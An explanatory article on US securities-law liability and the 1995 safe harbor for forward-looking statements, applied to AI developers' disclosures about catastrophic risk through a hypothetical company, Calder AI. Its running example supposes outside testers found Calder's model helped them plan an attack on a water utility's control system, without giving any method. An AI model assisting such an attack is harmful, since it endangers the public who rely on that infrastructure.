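# Safe harbors for forward-looking statements and liability for misstating AI risk

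## When is a company liable for a false statement to investors?

US securities law makes companies liable for false and misleading statements to the people who buy their shares, but it protects many predictions. A safe harbor is a rule that protects a statement or an act from liability if the speaker meets stated conditions. The best-known one comes from the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 (PSLRA) and covers forward-looking statements, such as sales projections and business plans. AI developers now also make predictions about the chance that their products will contribute to a catastrophe. Once such a developer sells shares to the public, investors who lose money can sue it over what it said about those risks.

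Most of the liability comes from two federal statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 governs how companies issue securities. It requires anyone offering a security to the public to first register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), unless an exemption applies (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Securities Laws*, 2020). The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 deals mainly with the trading that follows. Its Section 10(b) forbids deception in connection with the purchase or sale of a security, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 implements that ban.

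Neither Section 10(b) nor the rule expressly gives investors a right to sue for damages, but judges inferred one, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014). Fraud suits of this kind are now the most common securities suits, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

### The elements of a Rule 10b-5 claim

Suppose Calder AI is a listed company whose shares trade at $50. In March its chief executive tells investors that outside testers found no serious safety failures in the company's new model. Two weeks earlier the testers had sent her a report describing how the model helped them plan an attack on a water utility's control system. In April an investor named Daniel buys 100 shares at $50. In June a newspaper publishes the report, two large customers cancel their contracts, and the shares drop to $40.

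Daniel must first show a **misstatement**. His is the easiest kind to show, because anyone can compare what the executive said with what the testers wrote.

The misstatement must also be **material**, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an omitted fact, courts ask whether there is a substantial likelihood that disclosure would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information" available. The law firm Proskauer quotes that test in *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*, its account of a 2011 case about Zicam, a cold remedy that made up 70% of its maker's sales. Shareholders alleged that the company had promoted Zicam's safety without disclosing reports that some users had lost their sense of smell, according to the government's brief, which the SEC published as *Matrixx Initiatives Inc. v. Siracusano*.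 The company wanted a rule that reports of harm are not material until they are statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule. The National Law Review quotes the justices' reasoning that doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so in certain cases reasonable investors would too. Calder therefore could not defend itself merely by pointing out that the testers' sample was small.

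The materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks that might not have led to a deal. A 1% chance of an event that would ruin a company can matter more to a shareholder than a 60% chance of a poor quarter. The test has no fixed threshold, and its result depends on the facts of each case. Magnitude means the event's significance for the company, so a disaster that harms strangers counts mostly through its effects on the business, such as lost customers, lawsuits and new regulation.

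**Scienter** is a guilty state of mind, which the U.S. Supreme Court has defined as an intent "to deceive, manipulate, or defraud." The Court repeated that definition in *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007) and noted that it had never decided whether recklessness is enough. Every federal appeals court that had considered the question by then had accepted recklessness, though they disagreed about how extreme it must be. An honest mistake does not violate the rule, even if it is careless.

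Many suits also run into trouble early over scienter. Under the PSLRA, a complaint must state specific facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of the guilty state of mind, and that inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. In *Tellabs*, the stock fell from a high of $67 to $15.87 after the chief executive assured the market that demand was strong. The shareholders cited 27 confidential sources in their amended complaint, but the trial judge still dismissed it for weak allegations about what the executive knew. The Supreme Court set the test and sent the case back without deciding whether the complaint met it. The PSLRA also halts the exchange of internal documents, with narrow exceptions, while a company's request for dismissal is pending. So Daniel may need to find out what the executive in his case knew before he can demand her email. The leaked report solves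 this problem for him because the testers addressed it to her. If it had sat unread in an engineer's inbox, the innocent explanation would be much stronger.

The false statement must also have a **connection with a trade**, and only people who bought or sold the security can sue. Daniel meets this requirement because he bought shares. His sister already owned Calder shares and decided to keep them after hearing the executive, so she can't sue, even though she may have lost just as much.

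**Reliance** would be hard to prove if Daniel had to show that he heard the executive's remark and bought because of it. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court let investors skip that proof through a presumption called "fraud on the market." The price of a widely traded share generally reflects public information, including false statements, so anyone who buys at that price relies on them indirectly. In *Halliburton*, the Court kept the presumption and listed its requirements: the misstatement was public and material, the stock traded in an efficient market, and the investor traded after the misstatement but before the truth came out. The Court thought it enough that public information generally moves prices, even though economists dispute how efficient markets are. Calder can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the remark never affected its share price.

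The last two elements are **economic loss** and **loss causation**, a causal link between the misstatement and the loss. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), Daniel did not lose money merely by overpaying. Right after the purchase, a buyer can resell the share for what he paid, and if he does so before the truth comes out, the misstatement has cost him nothing.

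In *Dura*, investors alleged that the company had falsely claimed to expect regulatory approval of an asthma spray device. The shares fell from about $39 to about $21 in a day, but that day's news was about slow drug sales. When the company announced some eight months later that regulators would not approve the device, the price dipped and almost fully recovered within a week. The investors' claim about the device was insufficient because they alleged only that they had paid inflated prices.

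Daniel has a stronger claim, because Calder's shares fell when the testers' report came out. Suppose technology shares fell 6% that day. Then about $3 of the $10 drop was not caused by the lie, and his claim is worth about $7 a share, or $700. No lawyer would take a case like this for $700. But the presumption of reliance lets investors sue together as a class, and if others bought 20 million shares in the same period and still held them in June, their combined claim is worth about $140 million.

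### Section 11 and the honest mistake

A company that sells new shares to the public files a registration statement, which describes the business and its risks. Section 11 of the 1933 Act sets a much harsher rule for errors in that document. A buyer must show that the statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. The buyer does not have to prove scienter. He usually does not have to prove reliance either, unless he bought after the company published an earnings statement covering at least twelve months from the registration.

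Suppose Calder's testers had misplaced the water-utility result and sent the executive a summary that showed no problems, and she had repeated it in good faith in the registration statement. Daniel's Rule 10b-5 claim would fail, because nobody at Calder meant to deceive anyone or acted recklessly. Calder would still be liable under Section 11 as the issuer (the company whose shares were sold). An issuer's liability is strict, which means that honesty and care are no defense.

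Everyone who signed the registration statement can also be liable under the statute, as can the directors, the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares), and accountants, engineers and similar experts who agreed to be named as having prepared part of it. But these people have a **due diligence defense**. A director is not liable if she investigated reasonably, had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true, and did believe it. The standard for what is reasonable is the care a prudent person would take in managing their own property. For passages that rest on someone else's expert authority, it is enough that she did not believe they were false and had no reasonable ground to.

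Section 11 also shifts the burden on causation from Daniel to Calder, which would have to prove that something other than the false statement caused the price to fall. But the statute limits damages by capping the purchase price Daniel can claim at the public offering price. If Calder sold the shares to the public at $45, and Daniel bought at $50 and sold at $40, he can claim at most $5 a share. He must also sue within a year of when he discovered the error or should have discovered it, and no more than three years after the offering. Section 11 covers only the registration statement, so a claim over an interview or a safety report on the company's website would fall under Rule 10b-5.

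### Who can sue

Investors can sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC can bring civil cases under it, and the Justice Department can prosecute. In *Tellabs*, the U.S. Supreme Court described private suits as an essential supplement to the government's cases. The SEC does not need to show that any investor relied on a statement or lost money because of it.

People harmed by the product itself are not on this list. Suppose someone does use Calder's model to attack a water utility, and a resident of the town falls ill. Her injury is far worse than Daniel's $700 loss, and the executive's lie about the testing may be part of why nobody stopped the attack. She still has no claim under Rule 10b-5 or Section 11, because she bought no shares. She would have to sue under other law, such as negligence or product liability. Securities law treats false statements about danger as a problem of mispriced shares,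 and any protection it gives the public is incidental.

### Lies, half-truths and silence

Calder's executive could have kept the testers' finding from investors in other ways. She could have left out the water utility and said only, truthfully, that outside testers spent three months on the model and praised how it refused requests for malware. Or she could have said nothing about testing.

The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished between these cases in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule capping the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market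 for No. 6 fuel oil was shrinking, and its shares fell about 41%. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5, citing Item 303, an SEC regulation that requires companies to describe known trends likely to affect their revenue.

The justices ruled unanimously that violating Item 303 does not by itself support such a suit. Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits untrue statements and the omission of facts needed to make the "statements made" not misleading, so a plaintiff must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. A half-truth, which is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out a fact that would change its meaning, can violate the rule. The Court borrowed an example from contract law, in which a seller of land mentions two possible new roads nearby but not a third that might cut the property in half. Pure silence does not violate the rule. The Court compared a half-truth to a child telling his parents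 he had dessert when he ate a whole cake, and pure silence to a child telling them nothing.

Section 11 also differs in expressly covering the omission of a fact "required to be stated" in a registration statement, so silence can create liability if a rule required the disclosure. The SEC can also still act against a company that ignores Item 303. The U.S. Supreme Court left several points open, including exactly when a statement becomes a half-truth and whether the other two clauses of Rule 10b-5, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices, might apply to pure silence.

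Somewhat perversely, Calder exposes itself to a private suit if it praises the testing while hiding the bad result, but may not if it never mentions the testing.

### Puffery

Courts don't hold companies liable for **puffery**, meaning claims so general that no reasonable investor would rely on them. "We take safety seriously" is a typical example, and "our safeguards are world-class" probably is too. Such claims are immaterial because investors expect companies to praise themselves and discount the praise, so it adds nothing to the total mix of information. "No outside tester has got past our safeguards" is not puffery, because it is a factual claim that someone can check. The boundary is not always clear and can depend on context. For example, if a company responds to a pointed question about a particular test with general praise, the praise may imply an answer to that question.

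### Predictions

The analysis so far works best for statements about the past and present. Suppose instead that Calder's executive tells investors she puts the chance of a serious attack using the model at 1% over the next two years. In March, there is no fact to check this estimate against. A court can examine what she believed and what evidence she had (statements of opinion have their own case law), but the outcome is still unknown, and even once known it may be weak evidence of whether she was honest.

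An honest estimate can turn out to be wrong, or merely look wrong. Suppose an executive tells investors that the chance of an attack is 1%, which is her sincere view after careful work, and an attack follows. The attack doesn't show that her estimate was bad, since events with a 1% chance happen about one time in a hundred. But the share price falls, and investors can tie their losses to a specific date. Courts have long refused to treat a bad outcome as proof of an earlier lie, which they call "fraud by hindsight," and the PSLRA's safe harbor gives many predictions further protection from such suits.

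An executive may also lie about a risk that never materializes. Suppose she privately believes there is a 20% chance of a serious AI incident within two years, tells investors the chance is 1%, and no incident occurs. If her private estimate was sound, that outcome was 80% likely. She still misled everyone who bought the shares about the risk they were taking on. But unless her real estimate becomes public and the share price drops, no investor has the loss that *Dura* requires, and probably no one ever learns that there were grounds to sue.

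## How does the 1995 safe harbor protect predictions?

For decades the SEC barred projections from the documents that companies file with it. According to its 1994 policy review, *Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements*, the SEC considered projections inherently unreliable and thought unsophisticated investors would trust them too much. The officials who studied the ban in 1969 conceded that most investment decisions rest on estimates of future earnings, but they still wanted to keep the ban, partly because projections would expose companies to more lawsuits.

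In 1973 the SEC changed course and announced that it would let companies publish projections and would protect them from antifraud liability. Its first detailed proposal, in 1975, would have required companies to list their past projections in each annual report, next to the actual results. Commenters objected, and the SEC withdrew the proposal a year later.

The SEC adopted a safe harbor in 1979, as Rule 175 under the 1933 Act and the nearly identical Rule 3b-6 under the 1934 Act. Under Rule 175, a forward-looking statement does not count as fraudulent unless someone shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it or did not make it in good faith (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule covers only predictions that appear in SEC filings or annual reports to shareholders, or that the company reaffirms in one of those documents.

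The SEC worried that investors might find it impossible to prove that a forecast lacked a reasonable basis, so it suggested putting the burden of proof on companies. Some commenters replied that such a rule might be worse than none. The SEC then put the burden on investors, reasoning that they could get the evidence they needed through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. In 1995 Congress kept the burden on investors but delayed their access to discovery, which undercut the SEC's reasoning.

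Companies rarely invoked the 1979 rules. Most of the predictions that led to lawsuits appeared outside SEC filings, where the rules did not apply. A judge also usually can't tell from the complaint alone whether a forecast was reasonable, so the rules seldom ended a case before the expensive stages of litigation began.

### The bespeaks caution doctrine

Meanwhile, judges were developing their own protection, the bespeaks caution doctrine, under which specific warnings beside a prediction can keep it from being misleading. Mondaq's *The Bespeaks Caution Doctrine* traces the idea to cases such as *Luce v. Edelstein* (1986), where courts reasoned that an investor who knows the material risks accepts them and can't claim fraud when one of them occurs.

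Judge Becker of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia wrote the leading opinion in 1993, in a case about the Taj Mahal, a casino hotel in Atlantic City. Investors who had bought bonds to finance the casino sued Donald Trump and his companies, and the court upheld the dismissal of their suits. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 104-98* quotes the central passage, in which the court held that cautionary language, "if sufficient," makes an alleged misstatement immaterial as a matter of law. The argument relies on the "total mix" test for materiality. If an offering document explains in detail why its hopeful forecast might fail, the forecast may add little to what a reasonable investor takes from the whole document. The warnings must be substantive and tailored to the particular prediction. Some other courts reached the same result on the ground that nobody could reasonably rely on a forecast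 with such warnings beside it.

The SEC counted seven federal appeals courts that had applied the doctrine by October 1994. The Eleventh Circuit joined them in February 1995 with *Saltzberg v. TM Sterling/Austin Associates, Ltd*.

### Why Congress acted

Congress wanted companies to publish more forecasts and judges to be able to dismiss weak suits early. In its report on the final bill, Congress argued that fear of lawsuits over inaccurate projections had "muzzled" corporate managers. Technology companies were especially exposed because their share prices moved so much. The SEC had been more guarded, writing of a threat of litigation "whether real or perceived." The evidence was mostly testimony. The National Venture Capital Association presented a study in which over two-thirds of venture capital firms were reluctant to discuss their performance publicly because of the threat of lawsuits,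 and a former SEC commissioner described lawyers scrubbing filings until they were bland. The association had an interest in the outcome, and a survey about reluctance doesn't measure how much useful information investors lost.

Before the bill passed, the SEC had collected several proposals for a new safe harbor. Two of them, both from law professors, resemble parts of what Congress adopted. John Coffee proposed protecting predictions that came with clear and specific warnings. Joseph Grundfest proposed that investors who sue over an optimistic projection should have to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. Either proposal alone would have left some dishonest or careless forecasters open to liability. The statute contains a version of each, joined by "or," so a company needs to satisfy only one.

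President Clinton vetoed the bill on December 19, 1995. The House overrode the veto the next day, and the Senate did so on December 22 (U.S. Congress, *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995*, 1995, legislative history).

### Which predictions the statute covers

The safe harbor appears in two sections of the U.S. Code, in nearly identical words. One applies to claims under the 1934 Act, including Rule 10b-5 claims, and the other applies to claims under the 1933 Act, including Section 11 claims.

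The safe harbor applies only if the company is already required to file regular reports with the SEC when it makes the prediction. It also protects the company's officers, directors, employees and hired outside reviewers when they speak on its behalf, and underwriters when they use information from the company. A private company with no reporting duties gets no protection, however large it is.

It isn't enough for a statement to be about the future. The statute defines a forward-looking statement as one of the following:

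- a projection of revenue, income, capital spending or another financial item
- management's plans and objectives for future operations, including those for products and services
- a statement about future economic performance
- the assumptions behind any of these
- a report by an outside reviewer whom the company hired, to the extent that it assesses the company's own forward-looking statement
- a projection of anything else that the SEC specifies by rule.

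The entry on assumptions is awkward because an assumption behind a forecast can be a claim about the present, such as "our largest customer has renewed its contract." In *The Statutory Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (1998), Richard Rosen, a lawyer who defended companies in securities suits, expected courts not to protect a false statement of existing fact merely because a company had listed it as an assumption. A statement in the present tense can also count as a prediction. Rosen cites a case in which a company announced that its recent difficulties were "now behind us," and the judge treated this as a prediction of better results.

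The statute also has a long list of exclusions. The most important one for a company about to list its shares is for statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Statements in financial statements prepared under standard US accounting principles are also excluded. As FindLaw's *The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995* points out, the safe harbor can therefore cover a passage about a possible future liability in the body of an annual report but not the same passage in the footnotes to the accounts. Other exclusions apply to tender offers (public bids to buy a company's shares), investment companies, partnerships and issuers of very cheap "penny stock."

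Unless the SEC decides otherwise, a company's predictions about its business also lose protection for three years after a court or agency finds that the company violated the antifraud rules or orders it not to violate them in future. Congress explained the exclusions as a cautious start with established companies, and expected the SEC to extend the protection as it gained experience.

### Three routes to protection

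Suppose Calder AI issues a press release in February forecasting revenue of $2 billion for the year. In October it announces that revenue will be closer to $1.5 billion, and its shares fall. Daniel, who bought shares after the February release, sues under Rule 10b-5. Calder already reports to the SEC, the statute lists revenue projections as forward-looking statements, and no exclusion applies. The safe harbor could therefore protect Calder in three ways.

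**Meaningful cautionary language.** The safe harbor protects Calder if the company identified the forecast as forward-looking and put meaningful warnings beside it, naming important factors that could make the forecast wrong. Suppose the release warned that two customers provide 40% of Calder's revenue and can leave at 60 days' notice, and that a chip shortage could delay its next product. Neither problem occurs, but revenue falls short because a competitor halves its prices.

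Calder probably still wins. Congress wrote that a company has to name important factors but not all of them, and that it doesn't lose protection by failing to name the one that makes the prediction wrong. It also wrote that courts following this route should examine only the warnings, not what the speaker believed. Judges have been troubled by whether that protects even a forecast the speaker knew to be false.

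If the release had warned only that results could differ because of "economic conditions, competition and other factors," Daniel could reply that this was boilerplate. Congress intended such warnings to fail. According to Rosen, the original House bill would have required only a statement that actual results could differ from the prediction. The final text requires more, but Congress rejected an SEC proposal that companies name the factors "most likely" to cause a different result. Coffee's proposal went further and would have required warnings that let a reasonable person tell the approximate level of risk. Under the statute, Calder can warn that its two biggest customers might leave and not say whether it puts the chance at 2% or 60%.

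**Immateriality.** Calder is also protected if the forecast was immaterial, but a figure of $2 billion is far too specific to be immaterial. If the chief executive had written only that she expected "strong growth," she would have had a good chance of protection, even without any warnings. Rosen lists predictions that courts have dismissed as immaterial, including that a company "should deliver income growth consistent with its historically superior performance." In another case, Judge Richard Posner wrote that on hearing such a vague claim "the heart of a reasonable investor does not begin to flutter." This protection applies the existing materiality rule, so the speaker's state of mind doesn't matter here either.

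**No proof of actual knowledge.** Now suppose that the release gave the $2 billion figure with only boilerplate warnings. Calder still isn't liable unless Daniel proves that an executive officer made or approved the forecast with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. The outcome may depend on who had seen what inside the company. Say that Calder's finance team had a spreadsheet in February that projected $1.5 billion:

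- The chief executive read the spreadsheet, accepted its figures and approved the release anyway. Daniel can win, if he can prove it.
- She knew that the finance team had serious doubts, but approved the release without asking what they were. That may be reckless, and recklessness is enough for an ordinary Rule 10b-5 claim in most courts. It isn't actual knowledge, so the safe harbor protects Calder.
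- Only two analysts had seen the spreadsheet, and no executive officer knew that the forecast was wrong. Calder is protected, even though people inside the company knew better.

This route also changes liability under Section 11. Calder might repeat the forecast in a registration statement for a sale of shares after its IPO. The 1933 Act contains the same safe harbor, so if the other two routes don't protect Calder, an investor who sues over the forecast has to prove actual knowledge. Rosen saw this as replacing Section 11's usual strict liability for forward-looking statements.

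None of the routes protects a false claim about the present. If the company had also reported in the February release that its largest customer had renewed its contract, when that customer had already left, Daniel could sue over that sentence even if the safe harbor protected the forecast.

### The same forecast in an IPO

The result could also be different if Calder had published the $2 billion forecast earlier, in the registration statement for its IPO. The 1995 safe harbor would not apply, and Section 11 would expose Calder to liability without proof of intent.

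Calder could still rely on the older protections. Rule 175 covers registration statements, including those of companies that don't yet report to the SEC, and at least one federal appeals court has applied it to Section 11 claims. But Daniel could defeat that protection by showing that the forecast had no reasonable basis. If the chief executive had approved the figure without asking about her finance team's doubts, Daniel would have a fair chance. So Rule 175 might not protect a careless forecast in the IPO document, even though the same forecast could be safe in a press release a year after the IPO.

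According to *Forward-Looking Statements*, a compliance guide from the law firm Venable, the SEC generally considers it misleading to project revenue without also projecting a measure of income, such as net income or loss. Calder's forecast gives only revenue, so it could lose the protection of Rule 175. Calder could also invoke the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, but a court would then want its warnings to be specific to the forecast.

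### Spoken forecasts, updates and discovery

Executives often make forecasts aloud, on calls with analysts, where reading out a full list of risks would be impractical. The U.S. Code lets them refer listeners to written warnings instead. The speaker must identify the forecast as forward-looking, warn that actual results might differ materially, and direct listeners to a specific, readily available document that contains the meaningful warnings. Anything filed with the SEC or widely distributed counts as readily available. If Calder's chief executive forgets these steps, she may lose the protection of the written warnings, but Daniel would still have to prove that she knew the forecast was wrong.

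If a large customer leaves in May and the $2 billion forecast becomes unrealistic, the safe harbor does not require Calder to update it. But the safe harbor also doesn't remove any duty to update under other law, and whether such a duty existed was unsettled before 1995. When the SEC adopted its 1979 rules, it maintained that companies must correct projections that later events had made misleading, and in 1990 one federal appeals court recognized a duty to update some forward-looking statements. Calder's position would be worse if the chief executive repeated the forecast in June, because that would be a new statement, and a court could ask what she knew when she made it.

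The statute also helps companies with procedure. When Calder asks a judge to dismiss the case under the safe harbor, the judge must consider the warnings that Calder cites, as long as there is no material dispute about them. Daniel therefore can't keep them out by quoting only the forecast in his complaint. If Calder later asks for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) under the safe harbor, discovery stops while the judge considers the request, except on whether the safe harbor applies.

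These rules make the cautionary-language route especially valuable. A judge can compare a forecast with its warnings using public documents, but a dispute over actual knowledge depends on emails and spreadsheets that Daniel may not see unless his complaint survives the motion to dismiss.

### Who can still sue

The safe harbor applies only "in any private action," so it doesn't limit the SEC or criminal prosecutors. In the version where the chief executive recklessly approved the $2 billion forecast with boilerplate warnings, Daniel loses because he can't prove actual knowledge. The SEC can bring a case over the same press release and argue that recklessness is enough. The warnings might still help Calder, since the SEC has to show that the forecast was materially misleading in context, but they wouldn't protect it automatically.

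The statute doesn't cover claims under state law either. In 1998 Rosen thought this gap had badly weakened the safe harbor, because investors could sue in state court instead. Congress barred most class actions of that kind later that year.

The SEC can also widen the safe harbor by making rules that create further exemptions, if these serve the public interest and protect investors, or by adding new kinds of projection to the definition of a forward-looking statement. In principle, it could add estimates of safety incidents without a new act of Congress. It used this power in the safe harbor's early years for disclosures about market risks from derivatives, but Rosen found it reluctant to give companies more general guidance. One senior official told him on a conference panel that praising a company's warnings would hand it a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

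### How the three protections compare

A company can invoke more than one protection for the same forecast, and Venable advises using as many as are available. A company that the 1995 safe harbor excludes could file its press release with the SEC to gain the protection of the 1979 rules, but filing would also expose it to suits under the 1934 Act's separate provision on misleading statements in filed documents.

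| | Rule 175 and Rule 3b-6 | PSLRA safe harbor | Bespeaks caution doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | SEC rules, 1979 | Statute, 1995 | Court decisions, from the 1980s |
| Companies covered | Reporting companies, and others in certain filings | Reporting companies, with exclusions | Public and private companies |
| Where the prediction can appear | SEC filings and annual reports | Anywhere, written or spoken, with exclusions | Anywhere, if adequate warnings accompany it |
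| What protects it | A reasonable basis and good faith | Meaningful cautionary language, immateriality, or no proof of actual knowledge | Specific warnings tailored to the prediction |
| Reckless forecast with boilerplate warnings | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Forecast in an IPO | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| SEC enforcement | Text not limited to private suits | Does not apply | Developed mainly in private suits |

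## Can a company be protected when it knows its prediction is false?

Suppose Calder's chief executive believes the $1.5 billion figure in her finance team's spreadsheet but publishes the $2 billion forecast, this time with the specific warnings about the two big customers and the chip shortage. The warnings are true. Daniel later obtains the spreadsheet and an email in which she calls the $2 billion figure a fantasy.

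Daniel can prove actual knowledge, so the knowledge route doesn't protect Calder. But the statute joins its routes with "or," so if the warnings are meaningful, the safe harbor protects even a knowingly false prediction. Judges have disagreed about this since the 1990s, and the U.S. Supreme Court has not settled it.

### The argument over "or"

The text strongly supports the literal reading. A company whose executives didn't know that a forecast was false is already protected without any warnings. If knowing a forecast was false always removed protection, the cautionary-language route would protect nobody whom the knowledge route didn't already cover. Congress's instruction to examine only the warnings also supports this reading.

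By January 2007, when Rosen surveyed the case law again, nearly 230 trial court decisions had interpreted the safe harbor, and most courts that had faced the question read "or" literally. He singled out a decision about Gilat, a satellite company, in which a New York trial judge added a policy argument that no investor who has received meaningful warnings can reasonably rely on the forecast. That argument works better for honest forecasts than for lies, because a reader who learns that a forecast might fail will discount it for uncertainty but has no reason to discount it for the chance that the speaker doesn't believe it.

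Critics call the literal reading a "license to lie." Matthew Brinker, then a law student, summed up its effect in *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012) as "if there is caution, there is never fraud." He thought Congress had meant to keep securities law's long-standing distinction between a forecast that merely turned out wrong and one made to deceive.

Rosen replied that an allegation of lying doesn't prove that anyone lied. Investors can allege that executives knew the truth whenever results fall well short of a forecast, and even a baseless suit is expensive to defend. If judges had to look into what executives knew, an honest company that gave detailed warnings could still face years of litigation. On this view, the law protects some liars to spare honest forecasters long lawsuits. Nobody can tell from court records how many defendants lied and how many were honest,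 because judges usually dismiss these cases before companies have to hand over internal documents.

Brinker proposed a way to keep the "or" without protecting companies that lie. Under his rule, warnings are meaningful only if they are specific to the company, tailored to the prediction, and reasonably reveal anything the company knows that makes the prediction false. Calder's warnings would fail because they leave out the finance team's figure.

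A company that followed this rule would have told investors its forecast was false, so it would hardly need a safe harbor. The rule comes close to turning the statute's "or" into "and." Brinker answered that honest companies would still get suits dismissed early, because the PSLRA already requires investors to plead specific facts that support a strong inference of knowledge. Under his proposal, a judge would look at knowledge only when the complaint contained such facts, as Daniel's would because of the email.

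### A forecast that left out a $104 million write-down

The leading case for the literal reading concerns Ivax, a maker of generic drugs. On September 30, 1996, the last day of its third quarter, Ivax forecast a $43 million loss for the quarter. Six weeks later it reported a $179 million loss. Of this, $104 million came from a write-down of goodwill, the accounting asset recorded when a company pays more for a business than its identifiable assets are worth. Investors alleged that the executives had already planned the write-down and deliberately left it out of their list of factors affecting the quarter.

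In *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, upheld the dismissal of the suit. Judge Cox treated the whole list as forward-looking, even though it mixed predictions with known facts such as a customer's bankruptcy. He found the warnings detailed and informative. He reasoned that they didn't have to mention goodwill because an investor has sufficient notice after being warned of risks "of a significance similar to that actually realized." He also held that the defendants' state of mind "is irrelevant" if the warnings are meaningful.

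The investors had asked to add public filings that they said showed the executives knew in September that a write-down was necessary. The court held that adding the filings would have been futile. The investors also argued that a forecast stops being forward-looking if the speaker knows it is wrong. Cox rejected that too, because the statutory definition doesn't mention the speaker's knowledge.

Ivax's warnings do not seem to have met the court's own test. In the September release, which the court reprinted, the chief executive wrote that the actual loss might differ from the forecast by "as much as several million dollars," but it differed by $136 million.

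The SEC also thought the ruling went too far, and supported part of the investors' request for a rehearing. It argued that a warning can't be meaningful if the company knowingly omits a fact far more important than the factors it lists. The Eleventh Circuit denied the rehearing in a short order, *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (2000), but the judges added that nobody had made this argument to them before and that they had not considered it. So *Harris* firmly supports ignoring the speaker's state of mind, but leaves open whether a company can be protected while hiding the most important fact. The same court repeated in 2010 that state of mind doesn't matter if the warnings are good, and the Sixth Circuit has also refused to look into it.

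Not all courts agreed. In 2007 Rosen reported that judges in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, consistently denied protection to predictions that companies knew were false. The First Circuit in Boston issued two conflicting opinions within about a year, although the remark in one of them favoring the literal reading wasn't necessary to the decision.

### Which risks must the warnings name?

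Even a judge who refuses to ask what an executive knew may have to decide whether the company warned of the "important" factors. To do that, the judge needs some idea of what the risks were when the company made the forecast.

Baxter, a maker of medical products, told investors in November 2001 that its revenue would grow by a "low teens" percentage in 2002. It repeated the forecast until July 2002, when it published disappointing results and its shares fell from $43 to $32. Investors alleged that Baxter had concealed several problems: its kidney-care division had missed internal budgets for years, the company had closed the plants that were its main source of low-cost dialysis products, and a sterility failure in March 2002 had forced it to destroy several batches of a major product, at a cost of more than $10 million.

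Baxter's warnings listed more than a dozen factors, including interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity and product testing. The trial judge thought that was enough, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, disagreed in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated* (2004). Judge Easterbrook accepted that a company needn't predict what will go wrong, but held that it must name the principal risks it objectively faces at the time. The court couldn't tell from the complaint and the public filings whether Baxter had done so. Otherwise, he reasoned, a company could list every line of business, say that any of them might have problems, and stay silent about "a precipice" in plain sight. He also noted that the warnings had stayed the same while the risks changed. The case could therefore proceed to discovery.

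Courts can apply the test without examining executives' state of mind, but most of the evidence about a company's main risks is in its internal documents, which makes early dismissal harder. Rosen called the ruling a significant departure from earlier law. In the two years after the ruling, judges within the Seventh Circuit ordered discovery when a company's warnings omitted the event that hurt it, while judges elsewhere mostly continued to rule on the warnings alone.

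Easterbrook acknowledged that the statute gave him little help. He pointed out that a safe harbor matters only when a company's disclosures are false or incomplete, but that in every such case investors can argue the warnings must have been inadequate. He called the wording a compromise between legislators who wanted a broad safe harbor and those who wanted none.

He also considered the best possible warning, in which Baxter would have given a range, such as growth of 8% to 18%, with the probability of a result near either end. He thought Baxter had surely made such estimates internally, and that publishing them would have helped the market price the shares. But the statute doesn't require a company to attach probabilities to bad outcomes or to explain its assumptions. Details can help competitors, and a company that must publish too much may stop making forecasts. He added that some uncertainties,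 such as whether Congress will change Medicare's drug coverage, are hard to put into numbers.

The Second Circuit in New York faced the same problem in a case against American Express. The company's financial advice division had invested heavily in high-yield debt, including junk bonds, and lost $182 million on it in the first quarter of 2001. In early May, managers told the chief executive, Kenneth Chenault, that even its supposedly safer investments might be deteriorating. When he asked how bad it was, the head of the division replied, "We really don't know enough to even give you a range." On May 15 the company told investors it expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower" than in the first quarter. In July it announced a further loss of $826 million.

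In *Slayton v. American Express Company* (2010), American Express pointed to its warning that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could cause further losses. The court found this too vague. Even on a generous reading, it amounted to a warning that the portfolio would lose money if it deteriorated. The company had also used the same wording since at least January, before its managers received the bad news.

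American Express had known about a specific, major risk and hadn't warned of it. The judges were more troubled by whether a company in that position could ever rely on cautionary language for protection, though they didn't have to decide this. Congress had told courts to ignore what the speaker knew, but it also wanted warnings about factors that could "realistically" change the result. The judges saw no sensible way to identify those factors without asking what the company knew, and they suggested that Congress might wish to clarify the statute.

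### How much must an executive know?

American Express still won under the actual-knowledge part of the safe harbor. Everyone in the case accepted the SEC's proposed standard, under which a prediction implies that the speaker genuinely believes it, that the belief has a reasonable basis, and that the speaker isn't aware of undisclosed facts that seriously undermine it. A speaker who knows that any of these implied claims is untrue has actual knowledge that the prediction is misleading.

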